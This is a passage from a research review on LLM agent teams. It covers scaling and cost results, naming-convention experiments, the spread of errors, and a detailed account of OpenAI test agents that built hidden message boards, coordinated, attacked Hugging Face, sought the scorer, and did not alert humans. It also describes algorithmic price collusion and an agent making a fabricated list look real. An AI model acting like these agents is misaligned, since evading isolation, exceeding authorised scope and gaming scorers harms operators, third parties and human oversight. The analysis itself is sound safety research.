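Using workers only to plan and explore raised the average score by 3.8 points per $100 of total cost, while no other use gained more than 2.4. The workers could probe different parts of the program before the lead wrote and tested the new program alone. These teams matched the score of teams that used workers at every stage and cost half as much.

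Cheaper workers helped with planning but not with writing code. When a lead agent running Sol used the smaller model Luna for its planners, the team achieved 47.5% of an all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its added cost. When Luna workers wrote code instead, the team scored below a single Sol agent. The best use of workers also depends on the task. On a benchmark that supplied the program's layout in advance, there was less to discover, and help with writing code was more valuable.

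When a task has an automatic scorer, many agents can attempt it and only the best attempt counts. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of using 100 agents on such tasks: 100 agents working alone, one team of 100, and ten separate teams of ten. Agents in a team had no manager and shared notes in a forum. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours.

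Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks. They also beat the team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one, by 8% to 30%, although they ran very large teams only a few times. A simple model explains why. If attempts are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

μ + σa_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. On a task called Graph Node Classification, a single agent had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, while a team of ten had 79.0 and 8.5. The model therefore predicts

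- 100 agents alone: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams' lead here is 12.7%, and the measured lead was 17.0%. The team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it gains nothing from luck and needs a high mean, but the mean fell when teams grew from 64 to 100 agents.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator that assigned all the work, the teams did worse than both the forum teams and the separate agents on all three reported tasks. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could learn of one another's discoveries only through it. The strong result for centralised teams on financial questions is consistent with this, because each subagent there had a different part of the answer to find. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, every agent was trying to improve the same solution, so a discovery by one was immediately useful to the rest.

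In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) also studied teams without roles or a manager. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of agents that shared a directory solved as many tasks as four times that number of agents working alone. But agents working alone could do better when compute was limited or there was no clear measure of progress.

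Results on other kinds of work are less favourable to teams. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports no reliable advantage for a team of three over one agent. Both completed 73.9% of the test tasks even when the team had two to three times as much compute during an automated search for a better version of each system. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes pairs of coding agents that did worse than one agent alone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied groups of users who share something, such as a budget or a food order. In all four of their simulated environments, the group did better with one shared agent than with an agent for each user.

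### When dividing a task makes learning easier

A team that performs well might still be harder to train than a single agent. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (Su and Wu, ICML 2026) compares the two by *sample complexity*, the number of training examples that guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best available.

In their model, a response consists of K segments in a row. Either one agent writes them all, or K agents write one each in turn. The team's reward is the average of K rewards, one per segment. The subtasks are independent if each reward depends only on the prompt and its own segment, and dependent if it also depends on earlier segments.

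Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of examples that are enough are:

- one agent: d / ε²
- a team with independent subtasks: max(dᵢ) / ε²
- a team with dependent subtasks: K² × (d₁ + … + d_K) / ε²

d is roughly the number of trainable parameters in the single agent, and dᵢ the number in agent i. If the subtasks are independent, one set of examples can train all the agents, so only the hardest subtask determines how many examples are needed. If the subtasks are dependent, the errors of all K agents can add up, so each agent's error must be K times smaller. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many examples.

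Suppose four agents each have a quarter of the single agent's parameters. The team needs a quarter as many examples as the single agent if the subtasks are independent, but 16 times as many if they are dependent. To need no more examples than the single agent in the dependent case, the team could have at most a sixteenth of the single agent's parameters in total.

The results are derived assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the parameters are bounded, a small change in the parameters changes the policy only slightly, and responses have a maximum length. The training examples must also be independent draws from a fixed distribution, an assumption that fits poorly when a subagent's briefs change while its orchestrator learns.

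The gain for independent subtasks also comes from splitting the parameters among the agents. In many LLM teams, every agent trains a full copy of the same model. Each dᵢ then equals d, so the team loses its advantage on independent subtasks, and four agents with dependent subtasks need 64 times as many examples as one. These formulas give upper limits on what training requires, so a team with a smaller limit may not learn faster in practice.

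Su and Wu also consider tasks that look independent but aren't. If α is the largest possible difference between the true reward and the average of the separate rewards, the number of examples the team needs scales with 1/(ε − 2α)² instead of 1/ε², and the guarantee holds only if ε is greater than 2α. With four equal agents, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.02, the team needs 0.25 / 0.36, or about 69%, of the examples that one agent needs. With α = 0.03, it needs 0.25 / 0.16, or about 156%. The battery comparison would have this problem if two of the companies shared a plant.

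Small experiments were consistent with the theory. Su and Wu trained simple neural networks on artificial data, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on school maths problems. Teams learned faster than a single agent when each agent had a separate question, but more slowly when one agent had to think and the next had to solve. None of these teams had an orchestrator or worked in parallel, so the results concern the division of a task and not the other features of an LLM agent team.

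### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test gives the team and the single agent the same budget, but the answer depends on what the budget measures.

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Number of model calls | How much each call reads and writes |
| Number of tokens | Price, which depends on the model and the type of token |
| Cost in dollars | How long the user waits |
| Elapsed time | How many agents run at once, and so the cost |

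The tokens a system uses for thinking are hard to count. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares systems on questions that require several linked facts, and gives each system the same limit on thinking tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 55.1% of questions correctly and a team of agents working in sequence answered 50.7%. With a limit of 100 tokens, the team answered 46.2% correctly and the single agent 33.3%. But the team also wrote an estimated 753 tokens of visible text, compared with 197 for the single agent, so it may have done much of its thinking in text that the limit didn't cover.

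Cost in dollars is usually the best measure to hold equal, because it includes everything the orchestrator and subagents read and write. Adding an orchestrator often raises this cost considerably. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that it multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models. Elapsed time needs to be measured separately, and *MS-Eval* (2026) estimates it from the number of steps on the critical path.

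The single agent should also be able to use its whole budget well, and a longer run may not be enough for that. In Wang and colleagues' tests, doubling an agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its mean score on Graph Node Classification from 52.0 to 52.7, while giving 6 hours each to a team of two agents raised it by 5.4 points. If a scorer is available, the comparison should therefore include several single agents and keep the best result. If there is no scorer, the budget should also cover choosing among their answers. Samway and colleagues deliberately did not equalise budgets, so their results show that spending more on a team can produce a better program, but not whether spending the same amount on single agents would have produced a worse one.

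Researchers also need to choose the team before they see the test results. If they try ten teams and report the best, some of its lead will be luck. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, an August 2026 pilot study of tax decisions, avoids this by naming one team in advance for its main comparison at equal tokens and treating a later comparison with the most accurate team as a secondary check.

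For research like the battery comparison, a fair test of a team against a single agent would use many such requests and several budgets. It would give both systems the same model, tools and sources, and put equal effort into their prompts. Some requests should contain a surprise, such as a company that has sold its factories, and others a hidden connection, such as a plant with two owners. A team has an advantage when ten companies need separate searches, but a single agent that reads all ten sets of documents is more likely to notice that two of them describe the same plant.

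## Coordination without a controller, and whose goal it serves

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, agents that shared a forum did better than agents that took orders from an orchestrator. Nobody assigned work in the forum teams, so the agents had to coordinate some other way. Liao and colleagues describe LLM agents as coordinating in a "decentralized yet goal-aligned" way. Goal-aligned agents work toward the same goal, but it may not be the goal of their operator, the person or company that runs them.

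### What takes the controller's place

Agents without a controller still need a reason to cooperate, some shared habits and usually a way to exchange information. These come from different sources in classical MARL and in LLM agent teams.

| What agents share | Classical MARL | LLM agent teams |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | One reward for the whole team | The same instruction, or similar tasks |
| Habits | Conventions learned by training together | Similar training, often as copies of one model |
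| A language | Signals whose meaning the agents learn | Ordinary language |
| A channel | Whatever the designer supplied | Any file or service that several agents can write to |

The warehouse robots share a reward, so each gains when another delivers a shelf. Two robots that meet head-on in an aisle can pass safely if both keep left or if both keep right. But the reward is the same for both habits, so a team learns one or the other by chance. Robots from two separately trained teams might collide, even if each team works perfectly on its own.

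Agents can learn the meaning of signals in the same way. *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a game devised by the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sends a signal about the state of the world, a hearer acts on it, and both earn a reward if the action suits that state. Suppose one robot can flash red or blue to tell another whether an aisle is blocked. The colours mean nothing at first. If the second robot happens to turn back on red when the aisle is blocked, the reward makes both robots more likely to repeat their choices. Eventually they share a code, although the opposite code would have worked as well.

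LLM agents can skip most of this learning. An agent that reads "I have the German filings, please take the Korean ones" can act on the message even if it has never interacted with the sender. But natural language can be ambiguous, and Bădică and colleagues point out that the formal languages of older multi-agent systems were meant to limit ambiguity. Similar training also helps agents predict one another, because they tend to make the same choices. This tendency led Anthropic's agents to duplicate work, but it also makes it easier for an agent to guess where another will look for a message.

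Communication between LLM agents is harder for a designer to control. In a Dec-POMDP, the designer specifies everything each agent can observe, and information can travel only through those observations. An LLM agent can communicate anywhere it can write text that another agent can read, including a shared folder, a code comment or a file name. Many of these places exist for other purposes, and their operators may not think of them as channels.

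### Naming conventions

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether LLM agents can settle on a convention without a controller. Each group had 24 agents running the same model. Software repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included the results of its last five interactions. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a group, so the agents had no incentive to seek wider agreement.

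Groups nevertheless converged on a single letter with all four models tested. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 converged by the fifteenth round, while those running the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups with 26 letters to choose from.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference. The cause emerged in a test where Llama 3.1 agents chose between only Q and M. With no memory, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, not significantly different from half, so testing only a single agent's first choice would not have revealed the bias. It appeared after two failed interactions. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, next chose M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time.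 For an unbiased agent, these two rates would have been the same. By the third interaction, the overall share of M was 56.3%. Agents then met M in more of their successful interactions, which strengthened the bias further.

Group size can also change which option the agents settle on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible state of its memory, and used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 62.6% to 100% as the groups grew. Early luck often decides the result in small groups, but large enough groups settle on the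 same word every time, apart from a few cases in which the group never agrees.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses a version of the game with no rewards and no correct answer to study whether agreement reflects collective reasoning, bias or random sampling. It too reports that chance matters less in larger groups. Agreement among several agents is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

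Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a group would switch names. Once all agents were using one name, the researchers added some that always used the other. The share needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 in a group of 24, a majority), depending on the model and the name. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any outside pressure.

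An agent's position in a network can matter as much as the number of agents. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents in networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. In the most unequal network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 16% if they were placed at random, 35% if they had few neighbours, and 3% if they had the most. An attacker would therefore need about 300 of the best-connected agents, compared with 1,600 chosen at random.

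In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) question whether the original experiment shows anything spontaneous. They described the game to 14 models and found that most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is the best move. Many could also predict that the players would converge. The agents might therefore have been repeating published findings from their training data.

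Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked thought the game had only two players. If each pair had kept its first successful name, the group would have been stuck with several names. Agents reciting a known outcome should also have ignored the committed minorities. The reply makes a good case that the models were not following a script, although it can't rule out that knowledge of similar games helped them. For anyone who runs LLM agents, whether the agents can coordinate matters more than where that ability came from.

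### The message board at OpenAI

In the naming game, agents earned a reward for matching and could see each other's choices. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI began to coordinate even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents in separate virtual computers and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

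The main message board started on the evening of July 8. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that others were using the same service to install software, and used it to leave a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The first agent may well have been right about its task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

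The agents had everything in the table above, though no one had planned it. Their tasks were similar, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal research model, while the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They could all write English and reach the same service.

### How roles and leaders arose

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget for working on it. The founder sent the newcomer its notes. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that it should find a way to delegate, "not own everything". It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments sent on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

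Nobody had appointed this leader, and it could not enforce its assignments. It had the founder's notes, plenty of time and other agents' willingness to help. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other leaders took over. The most important was the agent whose discovery had given the group much deeper access. The agents' hierarchy resembled Smith's contract net, in which a contractor can subdivide its task and manage others, except that no programmer had written the agents' protocol.

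The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to block a plan. In one case, a shared file vanished and its owner didn't respond. Another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The rules worked less well when one agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent.

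Some conventions spread much as names did in the naming game. On July 9 an agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have invented mailboxes independently, and it told others how to leave messages in its own. The practice spread gradually. One agent inspected a new mailbox seven minutes after it was created and copied the idea. On July 13, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published the keys needed to check these signatures.

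### Why agents helped one another

Most of the agents on the board had their own tasks and all had their own scores, so helping others could take up an agent's time without improving its score. Yet agents freely shared discoveries, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. Several agents described their help as altruistic in their chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

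The agents also had a common interest. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. Information about the scorer would therefore help every agent with an impossible task, and many hoped to find it at Hugging Face. The investigators used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The table lists the main motives, and an agent could have more than one.

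| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

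By these counts, altruism was a minor reason for joining the attack. The agents' main motive was based on a mistake, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer. OpenAI says the effort did not improve the agents' scores.

Altruism seems to have mattered more in the group's experiments, some of which could end the run of the agent that carried them out. Some agents recruited volunteers, looking for those with little budget left. Many volunteers also believed that the scorer would reject their work anyway because they had already seen the answer. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, and others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A recruiter reminded it of its promise and said the results would save hundreds of others.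 It eventually agreed, citing fairness and the "expected aggregate" benefit.

To illustrate that calculation with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment that would end its run would raise 200 other agents' chances by one percentage point each. On average, the group would lose 0.02 passes and gain two. An agent that valued only its own score would refuse to run the experiment, while one that valued every agent's score equally would run it. The volunteers therefore behaved somewhat as if they had the shared reward of a Dec-POMDP.

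The agents still gave some weight to their own interests. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt after estimating that it was more likely to spoil its result than improve it. Other agents became more cautious after one volunteer announced an experiment and never reported back.

OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. It believes this training generalised, so that agents sometimes looked for ways to collaborate when they didn't have the tool. OpenAI's technical report adds that agents occasionally used improvised channels during training and that training then reinforced the habit. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

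### The agents that objected

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but few acted on that knowledge. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it," and decided to continue.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious. OpenAI says that some agents "walked away" and quotes the reasoning of two, so others may also have declined. Some agents set narrower limits. One stayed in the attack but avoided actions that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A third agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had asked accepted the veto.

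No agent is known to have alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

### Aligned with one another, but not with the operator

OpenAI wanted to measure what each agent could do alone, but the agents pursued passing scores, and many began pursuing them for the group as well as for themselves. They were goal-aligned in that they worked toward a common goal, but that goal conflicted with the operator's.

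Agents can also be aligned with their operator without being aligned with one another. When a developer has two agents argue opposite sides of a question, the agents have opposing goals, but their disagreement serves the developer. Evidence that agents cooperate well is therefore not evidence that they are doing what the operator wants. The OpenAI agents shared their findings, divided the work, kept promises and covered for absent agents, and much of this would have scored highly on a test of teamwork alone.

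Cooperation also changed whose permission the agents sought. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no more right to approve the attack than the first did.

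Even so, agents overwrote one another's work, and some ignored requests to pause. At least one took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Some of the agents described the group as a single "swarm", which hides these disagreements.

### How far the evidence goes

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' analysis, expect that others remain, and could not rule out deliberate deception. The counts of motives come from this kind of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

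OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It allowed the report to include only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, which is why many of the others are paraphrased. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They focused on July 7 to 13, which leaves out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

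It is therefore open to dispute how unusual the incident was. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and misleading messages from peers. The company also found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure on ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt its customers use. But in its public summary of the same day, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

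Some of OpenAI's evidence suggests the incident was not an isolated accident. An agent had left a note for other agents during training as early as May 12, and an internal team saw agents using a message board later that month. In one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

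Press accounts emphasised different causes. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) focused on tasks that seemed impossible, which appear to have motivated the agents to cheat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on oversight. On June 27, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to agents using an earlier message board, but decided that the test could continue. The explanations are compatible. Seemingly impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass, and the response to the alert helps explain why OpenAI later restarted its tests without realising how much agents could communicate.

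*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning. This criticism is fair for the technical report but less so for the public summary, which quotes many short passages. But OpenAI chose those passages, so they can't show how common each kind of reasoning was.

### Collusion without messages

Classical learning agents had coordinated against other people's interests years earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues simulated competing firms that let algorithms set their prices. The algorithms used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. Each algorithm could see recent prices and learned from its own firm's profit. The algorithms could not send each other messages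 and had no instruction to cooperate.

The algorithms still learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues measured the result as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under ordinary competition, and π_M is the profit if the firms set prices together as a monopoly would. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9.

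High prices lasted because the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period under competition, 20 under monopoly and 18 when the algorithms collude, so that Δ is 0.8. A firm that undercuts its rival might earn 24 once and then 12 in each of the next five periods, for a total of 84. Keeping its price high would have earned it 6 × 18 = 108.

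These algorithms coordinated with even less than the OpenAI agents had, since they were rivals with separate rewards and no language. Repeated contact was enough because each algorithm's price affected what the other did next. Harmful coordination between learning agents is therefore not new, and it doesn't require them to be able to explain their plans to one another.

The OpenAI agents coordinated faster and in more varied ways than the pricing algorithms. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of simulated periods to learn one pattern of behaviour, and they could only choose prices from a list. The OpenAI agents set up roles, rules and joint projects within days, in a situation their operator had not designed. Collusion between the pricing algorithms raised the profits of the firms that ran them at their customers' expense, whereas the OpenAI agents acted against their own operator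 and an outside company.

The two kinds of coordination also leave different evidence. Prices alone may not show whether algorithms are colluding, so Calvano and colleagues forced a price cut and watched the response. The OpenAI agents left tens of thousands of plain-text messages and stated their plans in many of them. But OpenAI did not connect the agents' activity to the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, twelve days after the first request for help.

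## Errors, permissions and oversight in a team

The OpenAI agents pursued a goal that conflicted with their operator's, but a team can also do harm when every agent is trying to do what its operator wants. Agents use each other's output as input, so they can build on a mistake in another agent's brief or report.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each of the ten reports on battery makers has a 5% chance of containing a wrong figure, and the errors are independent. The probability that all ten reports are correct is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the comparison has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If a checker catches and corrects four out of five errors, each report's error rate falls to 1%, and the chance of an error in the comparison falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

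Agents that run the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a checker that also runs it may miss them. Suppose three agents vote on a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If all three are wrong about the same questions, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, no better than a single agent. Using different models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time (cited in Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, commissioned by the Australian government).

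The 40% figure also holds only if errors don't spread. A wrong capacity for company 3 doesn't change the report on company 4, but an error in a plan affects every agent that follows it. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment by Barrak with teams of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small share of the errors they received.

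Some errors spread through shared files instead of messages. In mid-2025, several agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from different companies share a digital environment. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a second agent, a Claude Sonnet model, to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with the list's name instead of reporting that there was no list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

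### How a false statement spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this process much like the spread of a disease. They follow one false statement through a team. An agent has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it, and sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has done so in round t. In the next round, this probability is

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

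The correction rate δ is the probability that an agent drops the statement in a given round. The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent adopts the statement after reading one output that contains it. The product Πⱼ covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. With β = 0.1, an agent that reads two outputs containing the statement adopts it with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

While the statement is still rare, its frequency changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round, so it spreads if

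βρ > δ

Here ρ is the network's *spectral radius*, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who reads whom. It measures how much the network multiplies a circulating false output each round. If six agents all read one another, each false output reaches five readers, so ρ = 5. In a star, the hub reaches five workers but each worker reaches only the hub. Two rounds multiply the false output by 5 × 1, so ρ = √5 ≈ 2.24 per round.

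With illustrative rates of β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the two teams fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

| Team of six | βρ | Factor per round | Factor after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| All connected | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.2 |

The sixfold growth applies only while few agents have adopted the statement. In the full equation, the share of agents in the connected team that hold it at any one time levels off at about 36%.

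The spectral radius measures only circulation, so the threshold misses errors that spread in one direction. If every agent passes its output to the next and nothing comes back, ρ is 0 and the formula predicts no growth, but a false statement can still travel down the whole chain. Similarly, a mistake in an orchestrator's briefs reaches every subagent in a single step, before anything circulates.

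### What happened in real teams

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to runs of LLM teams with different topologies. The last column gives the share of agents that had adopted the false statement by the end.

| Topology | Transmission rate β | Correction rate δ | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.670 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layers | 0.920 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layers with links between peers | 0.850 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
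| Mesh | 0.370 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The fitted correction rates are far below the illustrative 0.3. With so little correction, almost any team whose messages circulate is above the threshold, so the formula is little help in separating safe topologies from dangerous ones. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk. The fits are more useful as evidence that agents rarely dropped a false statement once they had adopted it.

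In one experiment, researchers built LLM teams with six popular software frameworks and gave the first agent in each team an outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

This result probably overstates the danger of ordinary mistakes, because the researchers put the notice in the agent's system-level instructions, which models learn to trust. When they inserted a false claim as a plain message instead, it seldom reached the final product, although it did in 46.7% of runs for one combination of framework and task. Claims made to look official or urgent succeeded far more often. Whether a false statement spreads thus depends heavily on how credible it looks to the first agents that read it.

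Xie and colleagues also argue that a false statement becomes harder to reverse as work builds on it. As evidence, they report that a correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of affected work, while one at step 6 came after 3.9. These averages indicate how much work a late correction might have to undo, but they would rise with delay even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones.

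### Whether a hub contains errors

Kim and colleagues estimated that centralised teams amplify errors only about a quarter as much as independent ones, which suggests that an orchestrator limits the spread of errors. But star topologies, which also have a central agent, were among those where errors spread fastest in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Both findings can be true because a central agent can either check what it receives or pass it on unchecked.

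Errors spread much further when they started at the hub than when they started with a worker. In star-shaped teams built with the LangGraph framework, a false statement had an infection rate of 100% if it began at the hub and 9.7% if it began with a worker. With the CrewAI framework, the rates were 100% and 15.9%.

The model gives every link the same transmission rate, so it can't represent a hub that is more sceptical than its workers. Using separate rates for the two directions fixes this. In a star with five workers, the quantity to compare with δ becomes

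√(5 × β_in × β_out)

where β_in is the hub's chance of adopting a worker's false statement and β_out is a worker's chance of adopting the hub's. Suppose β_out is 0.8. If the hub is equally trusting, the result is √(5 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8, and errors grow when δ = 0.3. If the hub checks reports and adopts only 1% of the false statements in them, the result is 0.2 and errors fade. The topology is the same in both cases.

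Even a careful hub can't protect the team from the hub's own errors in this way. If the battery orchestrator mistakenly treats every planned factory in Hungary as cancelled, it may tell all ten subagents to leave those factories out. The ten reports will then be consistent with one another and with the orchestrator's mistake. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the briefs or the final answer with the user's original request.

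A hub's ability to spot false reports also depends on its model. Anthropic had an agent make a series of decisions, such as choosing a route, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any source might be unreliable. It could detect the lies only because the scouts' reports partly overlapped, so false reports eventually contradicted true ones. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but accuracy with the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

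The battery subagents' reports barely overlap, because each covers a different company. Dividing the work this way avoids duplicated searches, but it also removes the contradictions that could reveal an error. An orchestrator could have two subagents each look up the most important figures, although this would repeat some searches.

### Checking each claim on the way

Xie and colleagues propose a layer of software between the agents. It splits every message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The layer forwards claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict the record to the sender, with the conflicting evidence. For any other claim, it either looks for evidence or forwards the claim labeled as unverified.

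Speed, the version that uses the fewest tokens, never looks for evidence. Balanced looks for evidence only for claims from influential agents, and Strict looks for it for every claim that the record can't settle. The table shows average results from tests in which the researchers inserted false claims. A usable result is a finished product without the false claim, and cost is the average number of tokens per usable result.

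| Method | Usable results | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Speed | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |

Speed, the version that uses the fewest tokens, provides most of the benefit. Strict needs 2.7 times as many tokens for a gain of five percentage points. Blocking suspect claims is essential. A version that detected them but didn't block them kept the final product clean in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and used nearly five times as many tokens as the undefended team.

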